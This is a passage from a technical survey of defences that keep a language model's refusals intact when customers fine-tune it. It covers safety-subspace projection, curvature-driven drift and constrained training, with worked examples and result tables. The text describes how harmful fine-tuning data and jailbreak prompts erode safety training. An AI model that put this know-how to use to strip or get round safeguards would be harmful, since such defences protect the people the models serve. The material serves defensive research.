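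A provider can prevent this by protecting a safety subspace, a small set of directions in weight space where changes most affect safe behaviour. Full projection removes the task gradient's components in those directions. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 2), and neither safety loss changes. Conflict-only projection removes only the −4 and leaves (0, 4, 2), so the weapons loss still falls and the customer keeps more of the update.

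### Estimating the subspace

A language model's weights come in matrices, and most methods estimate a separate subspace for each matrix. The usual tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix G as a sum of simple parts:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. If the first few are much larger than the rest, the first few parts reproduce nearly all of G, and G is approximately low-rank. The vectors in those parts are the directions to protect. If the columns of U are the protected u vectors, full projection replaces an update ΔW with ΔW − UUᵀΔW.

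Researchers have taken G from three places:

- **Safety gradients** show which changes to the weights would alter the safety loss at the moment. They require safe answers to train towards, or a classifier that can score the model's own answers.
- **Activations** are the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Running harmful prompts through the model shows which inputs each layer receives on such prompts, and this requires no answers.
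- **Weight differences** between the aligned model and its unaligned base version show where safety training moved the weights. They require a copy of the base model but no new safety data.

Conflict-only projection works with safety directions taken from gradients, but not with those taken from activations. The sign of a safety gradient shows whether a step along that direction helps or harms safety, so the projection can remove only the harmful steps. Activations show only the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce, so methods built on them block changes of either sign.

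### SPF and the single safety example

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, introduced safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which applies conflict-only projection to a low-rank safety subspace. They found that safety gradients occupy few directions while task gradients spread over many, and that the two often point in opposing directions. A single safety example was enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. In their experiments, SPF kept task performance and recovered nearly all of the model's original safety, even with adversarial customer data. They also proved that task training still converges and that the loss of safety is bounded.

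The customer might lose so little because the rank is low. If safety took up 32 of the 4,096 directions on one side of a weight matrix, and a task gradient were spread evenly over all 4,096, full projection would remove about 0.8 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and conflict-only projection would remove less.

The one-example estimate is more surprising, since SafeGrad with cross-entropy did badly with only ten safety examples. But SafeGrad also trains on its examples, and their gradient shrinks as the model memorises them. A method that uses an example only to find a direction doesn't have that problem. Refusals also tend to open with similar words, so the gradients of different refusals probably have a lot in common. One example would then be a good guide to refusing in general but not to anything else, so it would be unlikely to catch the misplaced privacy advice that Bakman's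 team found.

### Directions chosen before training

SaLoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace choose their directions before the customer's job starts and keep them throughout, so they need no safety gradient during training.

SaLoRA adds a fixed matrix to each LoRA adapter. The matrix removes from the adapter's output the directions that carry the original model's safety features.

AsFT treats the weight difference between an aligned and an unaligned model as a single alignment direction. In experiments, moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them at right angles quickly destroyed it. AsFT therefore penalises the part of each update at right angles to the alignment direction. This is nearly the reverse of keeping updates out of a safety subspace, because AsFT lets the model move along the alignment direction.

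*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GuardSpace, which uses activations to find its directions. GuardSpace runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the aligned starting model, records the inputs X to each layer, and finds the directions in which those inputs have no component. It then restricts the adapter to those directions by adding BAP to the layer's weights, where B and A are the two LoRA matrices and P is the projection onto those directions. Since PX is zero, the layer gives the same output on the recorded inputs whatever values B and A take.

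For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and harmful prompts always make them equal, as in (1, 1). The only unused direction is (1, −1). Projection turns an update of (3, 1) into (1, −1), which adds 1 − 1 = 0 on a harmful prompt. On a customer input of (2, 0), the original update would have added 6, but the projected one adds 2. The customer loses whatever part of the update depends on inputs that harmful prompts also use.

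GuardSpace also decomposes each weight matrix using the activations from harmful prompts. It freezes the components that matter most on those prompts and initializes the adapter from the 128 that matter least.

The table gives results for the Llama 2 7B chat model after fine-tuning on GSM8K arithmetic with 10 per cent harmful data.

| Scheme | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
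| Aligned starting model | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| No defence | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |
| GuardSpace with ordinary adapter start | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| GuardSpace without projection | 52.0 | 28.6 |

The retention share is 98 per cent for GuardSpace and 78 per cent for AsFT, and the projection accounts for nearly all of GuardSpace's safety. As the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 20 per cent, AsFT's harmful score increased from 2.4 to 20.8, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2 and 3.6. Individual runs were erratic. Undefended training scored 56.0 at a harmful ratio of 10 per cent but 34.0 at 15 per cent. Even so, GuardSpace's lead is too large and consistent to be noise.

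The projection needs enough harmful prompts to work well. With 120 prompts the harmful score was 24.8, and with more than about 220 it levelled off between 4 and 6. Building the projection from any one of three prompt collections, or from a mixture of them, gave similar results.

The guarantee is probably weaker in practice than in theory. Most layers of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of 15 tokens each would supply 7,800 input vectors, which together could use every direction. The program would then have to treat barely used directions as unused, and the layer's output would change slightly. GuardSpace can also be less accurate than plain mixing of safety examples. On Gemma 2, it scored 70.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 76.2 for plain mixing, and both had a harmful score of 2.8.

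OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment) is designed to preserve a model's general abilities during safety training, rather than its safety during task training. It estimates a low-rank subspace from gradients on a small set of general-ability data, recomputes it periodically, and removes the component of each safety gradient that lies in that subspace. It therefore suits a developer doing the original safety training better than a provider protecting that training from a customer's data.

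### Whether safety has directions of its own

All these methods assume that a program can block changes to safety without blocking much else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models and found no support for it.

Ponkshe and colleagues built candidate subspaces from the difference between each aligned model and its base version, and from the change made by a round of training on safe BeaverTails answers. They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each finished update that lay inside the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should have held a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. The candidate subspace held the same share of both, no more than a random subspace of the same size. The part inside affected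 behaviour more than a random part of equal length, but it improved mathematics as well as increasing harm. They conclude that the model is sensitive to any kind of training in these directions.

In another experiment, closer to a provider's problem, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on a file with 20 per cent harmful examples. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 74 to 81 per cent and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the candidate directions from the finished update lowered both. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

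They also compared the main directions of different updates, using a score from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Harmful updates overlapped more with mathematical updates than with the alignment update. Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

This is strong evidence against taking a fixed subspace from weight differences and removing it from a finished update. It is weaker evidence against projection during training, for two reasons. When training removes a direction at every step, later steps can find another way to learn the task, whereas removing it at the end discards whatever the model learned in that direction. The overlap score also ignores sign, which conflict-only projection depends on. For example, updates of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) overlap completely even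 though they are opposites.

SPF's findings are compatible with this result, because a subspace can be small without being exclusive to safety. *LSSF* (2026), which restores safety after fine-tuning by adding back the main components of a safety update, is harder to reconcile with it. *LSSF* reports that its low-rank safety subspace is separate from the model's general abilities and stays stable during fine-tuning. GuardSpace is a counterexample to the practical prediction, because it removed most of the harm while accuracy rose, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues expect projection to reduce harm only with a comparable loss of usefulness. GuardSpace needs only enough unused directions for the customer's task, a weaker requirement than a clean division between safe and harmful behaviour.

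### Curvature and drift

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a few directions, but argue that avoiding them at the start is not enough. The task gradient changes as the weights move, so training that begins at right angles to the safety directions can later turn towards them.

Their argument uses the Fisher matrix, F, which measures how strongly the model's answers on safety prompts respond to small changes in the weights. If d is the displacement from the aligned starting model, the KL divergence from that model's answers is approximately ½dᵀFd. The argument has three conditions:

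1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all of F, and F is large along each of them.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient g has almost no component in those directions at the start.
3. **Curvature coupling.** Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and let P project onto the sensitive directions. The vector PHg, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ, a positive number.

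The drift follows from the equation for training in very small steps, where t is training time and the weights move against the gradient:

dw/dt = −g(w)

The rate of change of this velocity is −H(dw/dt), which equals Hg. Expanding the path around its start gives

w(t) − w(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms in t³ and above

Condition 2 makes the first term negligible in the sensitive directions, so the second term takes over and the weighted drift is at least about γt²/2. Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so it is at least about

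½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the loss by 16, so safety could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Its safety loss is 8y², its task loss is ½(x − 1)² + ½xy + ½y², and training starts from (0, 0). The task gradient at the start is (−1, 0), which has no component along y. But as x grows, the ½xy term pushes y below zero. At training time t, y is −t²/4 to leading order and the safety loss is t⁴/2, which is 0.00005 at t = 0.1 and 0.0008 at t = 0.2.

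The t² drift follows from the conditions, except very early on, when any small initial overlap matters more. The proof does not establish the t⁴ law, although the law may well hold in many cases. The formula ½dᵀFd omits terms of the order of the displacement cubed, and the whole displacement grows in proportion to t, so the proof carries an error of order t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times as large as t⁴, so an error of that order could exceed the predicted loss.

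The theorem also describes training without projection. In the two-weight model, removing the y component from every step would keep y at zero no matter how the task loss curved. A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions turn as the weights move. Springer and colleagues show that limited turning does not cancel the drift in unprotected training, and they say that projections fail unless the program keeps updating them. They don't prove how fast safety declines under a fixed projection.

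The objection therefore applies only in part to methods that recompute the safety gradient at every step, as SafeGrad does. In the example, once y falls slightly below zero, the safety gradient points along y, so the conflict test detects the task's pull and the projection stops it. Some drift still happens first, because the safety gradient is zero at the start, and reversing that drift requires a safety term.

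The experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions dominated. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the sample size guarantees some of that concentration. The steep drop among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that a few directions dominate.

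They also computed an overlap score, which multiplies the final weight change by the Fisher matrix in the same way as ½dᵀFd. They trained two small models on seven datasets, including dialogue summaries, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning, but it had no clear relation to harm under LoRA, the method most providers would use. They suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture.

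They did not measure γ, track safety loss over time to look for a t⁴ curve, or test a projection method. Their conclusion that fine-tuning inevitably damages safety is also stronger than their results support. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a five-point scale before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or arithmetic.

Springer and colleagues call for methods that take curvature into account. Bach and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*. It uses second-order information to raise the loss on harmful answers while preserving task performance. The method repairs a model after fine-tuning, so it is not a test of whether better projection could have prevented the damage.

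### Re-estimating the directions every 16 steps

Re-estimating the subspace periodically is a way to handle safety directions that rotate during training, and it takes less compute. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between a safety step, called calibration, and a short block of training on the customer's data.

For calibration, the model answers 50 harmful prompts and the classifier Llama Guard 3 scores the answers. The program estimates the gradient of the safety score with respect to each weight matrix, takes its SVD, and keeps the 32 components with the largest singular values. It then moves the matrix a fixed distance along the sum of these components, each weighted by its singular value. Qi and colleagues prove that, to first order, no other change of the same rank and length would raise the estimated safety score more.

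The program then trains a LoRA adapter on customer data for 16 steps and compares the resulting update with the same 32 parts. For each part it computes a coefficient c, which is negative if the update lowers safety in that direction. It leaves positive coefficients alone. For a negative one it picks the new value z that minimises

½(z − c)² + ½λa²z²

where a is the part's singular value divided by the combined length of all 32, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The first term keeps the update close to what the customer's data produced, and the second penalises harm. Setting the slope to zero gives

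z = c / (1 + λa²)

This protection is mild. The squares of the 32 values of a add up to 1 and the experiments used λ = 1, so the formula can at most halve a harmful component. If there were only two components, with singular values of 4 and 3, a would be 0.8 and 0.6, and coefficients of −1 would become −0.61 and −0.74. With 32 equal singular values, each harmful component would shrink by only 3 per cent.

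Qi and colleagues chose the interval of 16 steps by measuring how fast the safety directions turn. They computed the cosine between the 32-part safety gradient at one calibration and the one some steps later. The cosine fell gradually enough for the directions to be reused for a while, and 16 steps was the longest interval they tried at which it stayed above 0.8 for all four models on all four tasks.

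They also varied the interval. These figures are averages over the four models and four tasks. Attack success is the percentage of 200 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals) that GPT-4o judged to have worked. The task score is the average of the accuracies on three tasks and a text-overlap score for summaries.

| Steps between calibrations | Attack success (%) | Task score |
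|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 78.7 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 79.5 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 80.7 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 24 | 11.7 | 80.8 |

When the interval between calibrations exceeded 16 steps, attack success rose faster and task performance barely improved. Outdated directions could explain this, but so could less safety training. Each job lasted 80 steps, so an interval of 4 allowed about 20 calibrations and an interval of 24 allowed three or four. Re-estimating the directions on a fixed schedule while holding the number of safety steps constant would separate the two effects.

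### How much comes from safety training

ASCENT's calibration trains the model to satisfy a safety classifier, so ASCENT does more than protect the model's existing safety. The ablation and two control experiments show how the method's parts interact. The controls used the same harmful prompts, classifier and calibration schedule as ASCENT. The table averages results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B over the four tasks.

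| Training | Attack success (%) | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 24.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.2 | 0 |
| One calibration at the start | 18.8 | −3.1 |
| One calibration, with suppression | 12.0 | +0.4 |
| Repeated calibration, no suppression | 18.6 | −6.6 |
| Repeated full-gradient steps, no suppression | 16.7 | −12.7 |
| ASCENT | 7.8 | +0.9 |

The changes in task score are relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A single calibration made the models safer than they had been before the customer's job. Repeating it without suppressing harmful components made them no safer and lowered the task score by twice as much, so access to the classifier does not explain the whole result. Using the full safety gradient instead of its 32 largest parts lowered the task score even further.

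Suppression made the largest difference, which is puzzling given how little it can remove. Adding it to repeated calibration improved the task score by 7.5 points and cut attack success by more than half. The formula gives a reason to expect better safety, but it doesn't explain why shrinking parts of the customer's update would help the customer's task. Qi and colleagues did not test suppression without calibration, so the experiments don't show how much a provider would gain from protecting the subspace alone.

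The other comparisons have the same limitation. In all 16 combinations of model and task, ASCENT had lower attack success than Safe LoRA (which projects the finished adapter using weight differences), SaLoRA, GuardSpace and a method that freezes safety-critical weights. None of those four reduced attack success below the starting model's level, but they are designed to preserve safety, not to add it. A comparison with the KL loss or a good set of refusals, using a similar amount of computation, would have been fairer.

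The comparison does test GuardSpace independently. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on harmless AG News data raised attack success from 24.0 to 39.0. With GuardSpace it still rose to 37.0, a retention share of 13 per cent. GuardSpace did much better on GSM8K, where attack success was 24.5, compared with 29.0 after ordinary training. The sampling error is about 3 points, so these figures are imprecise, but GuardSpace's near-perfect results in its own tests evidently don't carry over to every task or to jailbreak prompts.

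ASCENT's calibration steps appear small enough that curvature matters little within each one. Qi and colleagues compared the predicted change in safety with the change they measured on 100 new prompts. The correlation was 0.92 when Llama Guard scored the answers and 0.84 when GPT-4o did. With steps twice as long, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.68. The quality of the gradient estimate also matters, since an earlier estimator left attack success 6 to 8 points higher in every setting.

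The tests also used customer data with no harmful examples, so they do not show whether suppression that removes at most half of a harmful component could protect a model from a file designed to break its refusals. Qi and colleagues also left out the benchmark's 100 harmless prompts. A model can satisfy a safety classifier by refusing too much, as the early mixing experiments found, so a provider would need to check for excessive refusals before using ASCENT on a customer's model.

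## Setting a limit on safety loss instead of a weight

A weight on the safety loss controls how strongly training favours safety, but it does not fix how safe the finished model will be. A provider can instead choose that level and look for the weights w that minimise

h(w) subject to f(w) ≤ ε

where h is the task loss, f is the safety loss, and ε is the budget, the highest safety loss the provider will accept.

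In the one-weight model, the safety loss is w²/2 and the task loss is (w − 1)²/2. Limiting the safety loss to 0.02 gives w = 0.2. A weighted sum reaches the same point only if the provider sets the safety weight ρ to 4. Doubling the task loss would raise the required ρ to 8 but leave the limit at 0.02.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that limits should be the default for any non-negotiable requirement. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none met this requirement. A method that adjusts the weight during training met it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a good fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run. They also point out that raising a stated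 limit is more visible than lowering a weight, which can pass for routine tuning.

They accept that a penalty may suit a proxy measure with no clear threshold. Safety loss is arguably such a measure, since a cross-entropy of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular number of harmful answers. A budget relative to the starting model's loss is easier to interpret. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025), the loss on the protected data can rise by a chosen percentage. If the starting loss is 0.20 and the allowance is 10 per cent, the budget is 0.22. A relative budget doesn't work for SafeGrad's KL loss, which starts at zero and so needs an absolute one.

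### A weight that follows the violation

The usual way to enforce a limit is the primal-dual method. It trains on the weighted sum h + ρf, but changes ρ after each step:

ρ ← max(0, ρ + s(f(w) − ε))

where s is a step size. The safety weight rises while the safety loss is over budget and falls while it is under. If the loss stays under budget for long enough, ρ reaches zero and the model trains on the customer's data alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ρ as a learned price of breaking the limit.

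The method reacts late because ρ is a running total of past violations. Suppose the budget is 0.5, s is 1, ρ starts at zero, and the safety loss on four successive steps is 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. After each step, ρ is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The violation is largest on the second step, but the weight keeps rising until the loss returns to the budget. The weight is then probably too high, so the loss drops below the budget, and ρ starts to fall only after that happens.

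Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found such swings when training simulated robots. The weight ρ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the violation. They reduced the swings by making ρ also depend on the current violation and how fast it was changing. The basic method is still known to oscillate, and researchers continue to propose new controllers for it.

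Reacting late to a violation matters less in fine-tuning than in robotics, where a violation during training can break something. Customers receive only the final weights, so the provider can wait for the swings to die down or pick a checkpoint that meets the limit. But a job with a fixed number of steps may end while the safety loss is above the limit. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues first train at a fixed weight for a period, so that there is some protection from the start.

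### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Suppose the loss rises by 2.0 on 5 per cent of the safety prompts and does not change on the rest. The average loss rises by only 0.1, but if the loss is summed over each answer's tokens, the affected answers become about 7.4 times less likely. Improvements on some prompts can hide even more damage on others. If the loss rose by 2.0 on half the prompts and fell by 1.8 on the other half, the average would again rise by 0.1.

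Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove more generally, in *Beyond Average Safety*, that when the average worsening is limited to μ, a share α of examples can still worsen by more than τ whenever ατ is less than μ. With a limit of 0.1, for example, nearly 10 per cent of examples could worsen by more than 1.0.

This also happens in practice. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) gave each training example its own limit and adjustable weight. In their safety experiment, the average violation among the worst 5 per cent of test examples was 0.09 with these individual limits, against 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, neither tightening the average limit nor raising the penalty removed the large violations.

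*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to limits on averages in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It instead trains on the average of the worst outcomes, with a setting that lets the operator choose after training how cautious the model is.

### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab limit how many safety examples may get noticeably worse. For each example i, they measure the degradation relative to the aligned starting model, w₀:

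Δᵢ(w) = lossᵢ(w) − lossᵢ(w₀)

They then choose a threshold τ, the largest acceptable degradation, and a tolerated share α. The chance constraint is

share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α

With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of the safety examples. Because the limit applies to the change in loss, an example on which the starting model already had a high loss does not count toward the 5 per cent unless its loss rises by more than 0.1.

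Training can't use this constraint directly. An example either counts as a violation or doesn't, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the share exactly the same and the gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

φ(z) = max(1 + βz, 0), where z = Δᵢ − τ

The ramp is above 1 for every violation and never negative, so its average is at least the true share of violations. The constraint becomes

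g(w) = average of φ(Δᵢ − τ) − α ≤ 0

Any model that satisfies this also satisfies the chance constraint.

In the experiments, β was 10 and τ was 0.1, which simplifies the ramp to 10 × max(Δᵢ, 0). The constraint then requires the average degradation to be at or below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero so that they cannot offset degradation. This limit is very tight, but it still applies to an average.

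The ramp and the chance constraint can therefore accept different models. If 5 per cent of examples worsen by 2.0, the chance constraint is satisfied, because exactly the tolerated share is over the threshold. The ramp's average is 1.0, twenty times the allowed 0.05, so the ramp rejects the model. The ramp does better here because it accounts for the size of the violations, which Hounie and colleagues criticise chance constraints for ignoring. But the ramp would also reject a model on which every example had worsened by 0.006, far below the threshold.

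The ramp also gives the same gradient weight to an example that has worsened by 0.01 as to one that has worsened by 2.0. An exponential, exp(βz), would emphasise the worst examples. Entesari and Fazlyab show that it turns the constraint into a limit on entropic risk, a standard measure in finance. But at these settings, an example that had worsened by 2.0 would contribute about 180 million to the sum, so one bad example could dominate the gradient.

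### Correcting the step before it breaks the limit

Entesari and Fazlyab keep the model within the limit by changing the direction of each training step. If d is the direction in which the weights move, they require

∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ is a positive constant. When g is negative, the model has slack, and g may rise at a rate of up to κ times that slack. At the boundary, where g = 0, it may not rise at all. When g is positive, it has to fall, and faster the larger the excess.

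Among the directions that meet this condition, the program picks the one closest to the ordinary customer step, −∇h. The answer is

d = −∇h − c∇g, where c = max(0, (−∇g · ∇h + κg) / ‖∇g‖²)

This example reuses the two gradients from the SafeGrad example, where (1, 2) is now the constraint gradient ∇g and (6, −8) is the task gradient ∇h. Their inner product is −10 and the squared length of ∇g is 5, so if κ is 10, then c = (10 + 10g)/5.

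| g | Correction coefficient c | Gradient used | Change in g for a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | (6, −8) | +0.10 |
| −0.5 | 1 | (7, −6) | +0.05 |
| 0 | 2 | (8, −4) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | (9, −2) | −0.05 |

When the safety loss is far below its limit, the program takes the ordinary task step. When the loss is closer to the limit, the program uses the unweighted sum of the task and safety gradients. At the limit it uses A-GEM's projection, and above the limit it uses SafeGrad's update. Gradient projection is thus the special case that always treats the safety loss as exactly at its limit.

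Unlike A-GEM, the new rule can reverse a rise in safety loss, because any loss above the budget adds to the correction even when the two gradients do not conflict. It also allows more progress on the task than SafeGrad, which kept the one-weight model near w = 0. With a budget of 0.02, the new rule lets w move to 0.2 and holds it there. The correction coefficient is then 4, which is the safety-loss weight that a provider would otherwise have had to guess.

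The rule comes from control theory. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) proved that a model that starts within the limit and follows the rule in continuous time stays within it, so training can stop at any moment and the model will still meet the limit. As κ grows, the rule approaches ordinary projection applied only when the safety loss is at the limit.

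Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. To first order, a single step may then raise the safety loss as far as the limit, and must bring it back down to the limit if it is above it.

### A similar correction after the step

*SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same correction, but applies it after the customer step and to the safety loss itself. If the loss on a safety batch is above 0.2, the program moves the weights against the safety gradient just far enough that, to first order, the loss returns to 0.2. The correction coefficient cannot exceed the learning rate of 0.00005.

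That cap is so low that it probably sets the size of most corrections. If the safety loss exceeded its limit by 0.1, the full correction would fit under the cap only if the safety gradient had a norm above about 45. SPARD therefore usually takes an ordinary safety step when the limit is broken. Removing the cap on Qwen 2.5 7B lowered average attack success from 9.5 to 5.0 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic from 85.8 to 81.9 per cent.

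Each safety batch also contained just one example. The formula limits an average, but in practice the limit applied to one example at a time, so an easy refusal could not make up for a bad one on the same step. This may be part of why SPARD worked so well. Its 9.5 per cent compares with 19.0 per cent for the starting model and 87.9 per cent after training without a defence on arithmetic data with harmful examples added.

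### How sensitive the settings are

Entesari and Fazlyab varied their three settings on Qwen 3.5 4B, using SST-2 as the task and customer data that was half harmful. The fourth column of the table comes from the formula for g with every Δᵢ set to zero. The percentile column gives the 90th percentile of the harm probabilities that the classifier assigned to the answers.

| τ | α | β | g at the start | Harmful score (%) | 90th percentile of harm | Task accuracy (%) |
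|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.95 | 32.3 | 0.676 | 92.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.85 | 31.1 | 0.691 | 92.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 0.704 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | −0.05 | 32.0 | 0.707 | 92.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | −0.05 | 35.0 | 0.723 | 93.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | −0.01 | 31.3 | 0.704 | 92.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.10 | 30.0 | 0.723 | 92.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | −0.20 | 31.4 | 0.730 | 93.0 |
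| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 | 30.3 | 0.676 | 92.5 |

They conclude that the method is robust to these choices. Most of the harmful scores are within sampling error of one another, and so are the accuracies, which come from only 200 test sentences. The 90th percentile rises steadily with both τ and α, as expected from a looser limit.

In four of the nine runs, though, the starting model already broke the constraint. Those runs could satisfy it only by improving the model on many safety examples, so they tested further safety training as well as preserving existing safety. The sweep was also limited to SST-2, and the settings probably matter more on arithmetic.

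### The comparison with a primal-dual variant

Entesari and Fazlyab also solved the same constrained problem with the primal-dual method, which is faster because it needs no separate gradient for the constraint.

| Task | Harmful score, correction | Harmful score, primal-dual | Accuracy, correction | Accuracy, primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| AG News | 32.4 | 34.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
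| GSM8K | 30.3 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 15.5 |

Only the difference on GSM8K is clearly larger than the sampling error for 700 prompts. The paper attributes the correction's lower harm to staying within the limit throughout training. But the aligned starting model scored 17.0 per cent on GSM8K, so neither method had taught the model any arithmetic in these runs, and the comparison is weak evidence of which method would be safer when fine-tuning succeeds. For short classification tasks, the primal-dual method looks like a reasonable choice.

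### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that training stays within the limit assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. A real step can overshoot the limit because the constraint curves, particularly when κ lets the step use all the slack at once. The experiments also used AdamW, so, as with SafeGrad, even the first-order guarantee does not hold exactly.

The program estimated the constraint from ten safety examples at a time, which made the estimate noisy. If 5 per cent of the safety set had worsened, about 60 per cent of batches would contain no worsened example, and the program would make no correction on those steps. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small positive buffer to the estimate of g, so that the program makes corrections before it measures a violation.

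The constraint also covers only the answers in a fixed safety set. In one experiment, Antibody, a defence that begins during the original safety training, produced a version of Qwen 3.5 4B with a harmful score of 20.4. After fine-tuning under the chance constraint, with degradation measured from that safer model, the score was between 34.7 and 37.8 on the three tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab infer that the loss on the safety set does not measure all of the safety Antibody added, though they had not retuned τ for the new starting model. The safety set's answers came from BeaverTails, and safety training on them had already raised Llama 3.1's harmful score from 55.3 to 78.6 before any fine-tuning on customer data.

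A provider can add limits for behaviour that a set of refusals does not cover. Hounie and colleagues set a maximum probability of refusing each harmless request and a minimum probability of refusing each harmful one. Their model refused every held-out harmful prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 per cent. Limits on the average across requests gave the same refusal rate, but the win rate fell by 9 per cent. They did not test the method on customer files that contained harmful examples.

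The provider can also choose safety examples to suit the customer's file. As Chen and colleagues picked examples more similar to the file, attack success fell from 68.8 to 11.4 per cent, then rose to 16.6 per cent when the examples were so similar that they covered few kinds of harm. Both the file and the pool of safety examples contained harmful requests from BeaverTails, so the method could find refusals of closely related requests. It could not have done so for a kind of harm missing from the pool.

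## Comparing how much safety each scheme retains

Two studies ran several of these schemes on the same models and data. Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with mixing and *Lisa*, and Entesari and Fazlyab compared their chance-constrained method with *Lisa*, SafeGrad and several methods based on safety directions. SafeGrad did better than *Lisa* in almost every test, but by very different margins. It prevented more than 90 per cent of the added harm in Yi and colleagues' main test and about half in Entesari and Fazlyab's.

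### SafeGrad against mixing and *Lisa*

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 1,000 SST-2 examples and gave each scheme the same 100 safety examples. The table shows harmful scores.

| Harmful ratio | No defence | Mixing | *Lisa* | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
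| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 4.2 |

At a harmful ratio of 5 per cent, plain mixing was as safe as SafeGrad. It became steadily less safe as the ratio rose, probably because the number of harmful examples grew while the safety set stayed the same size. The file had two safety examples for each harmful one at 5 per cent, but only two for every five at 25 per cent.

The paper doesn't give the starting model's harmful score, so the share of safety each scheme retained can't be calculated exactly. But that score can't be below zero, which sets a minimum for each share. At a harmful ratio of 25 per cent, mixing retained at least 30 per cent of the starting model's safety, *Lisa* at least 17 per cent and SafeGrad at least 92 per cent.

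SafeGrad's lead held on other tasks and models. These harmful scores are averages over the five harmful ratios.

| Model and task | No defence | Mixing | *Lisa* | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SST-2 | 49.4 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3, AG News | 42.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 33.2 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 50.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, SST-2 | 45.5 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 5.8 |

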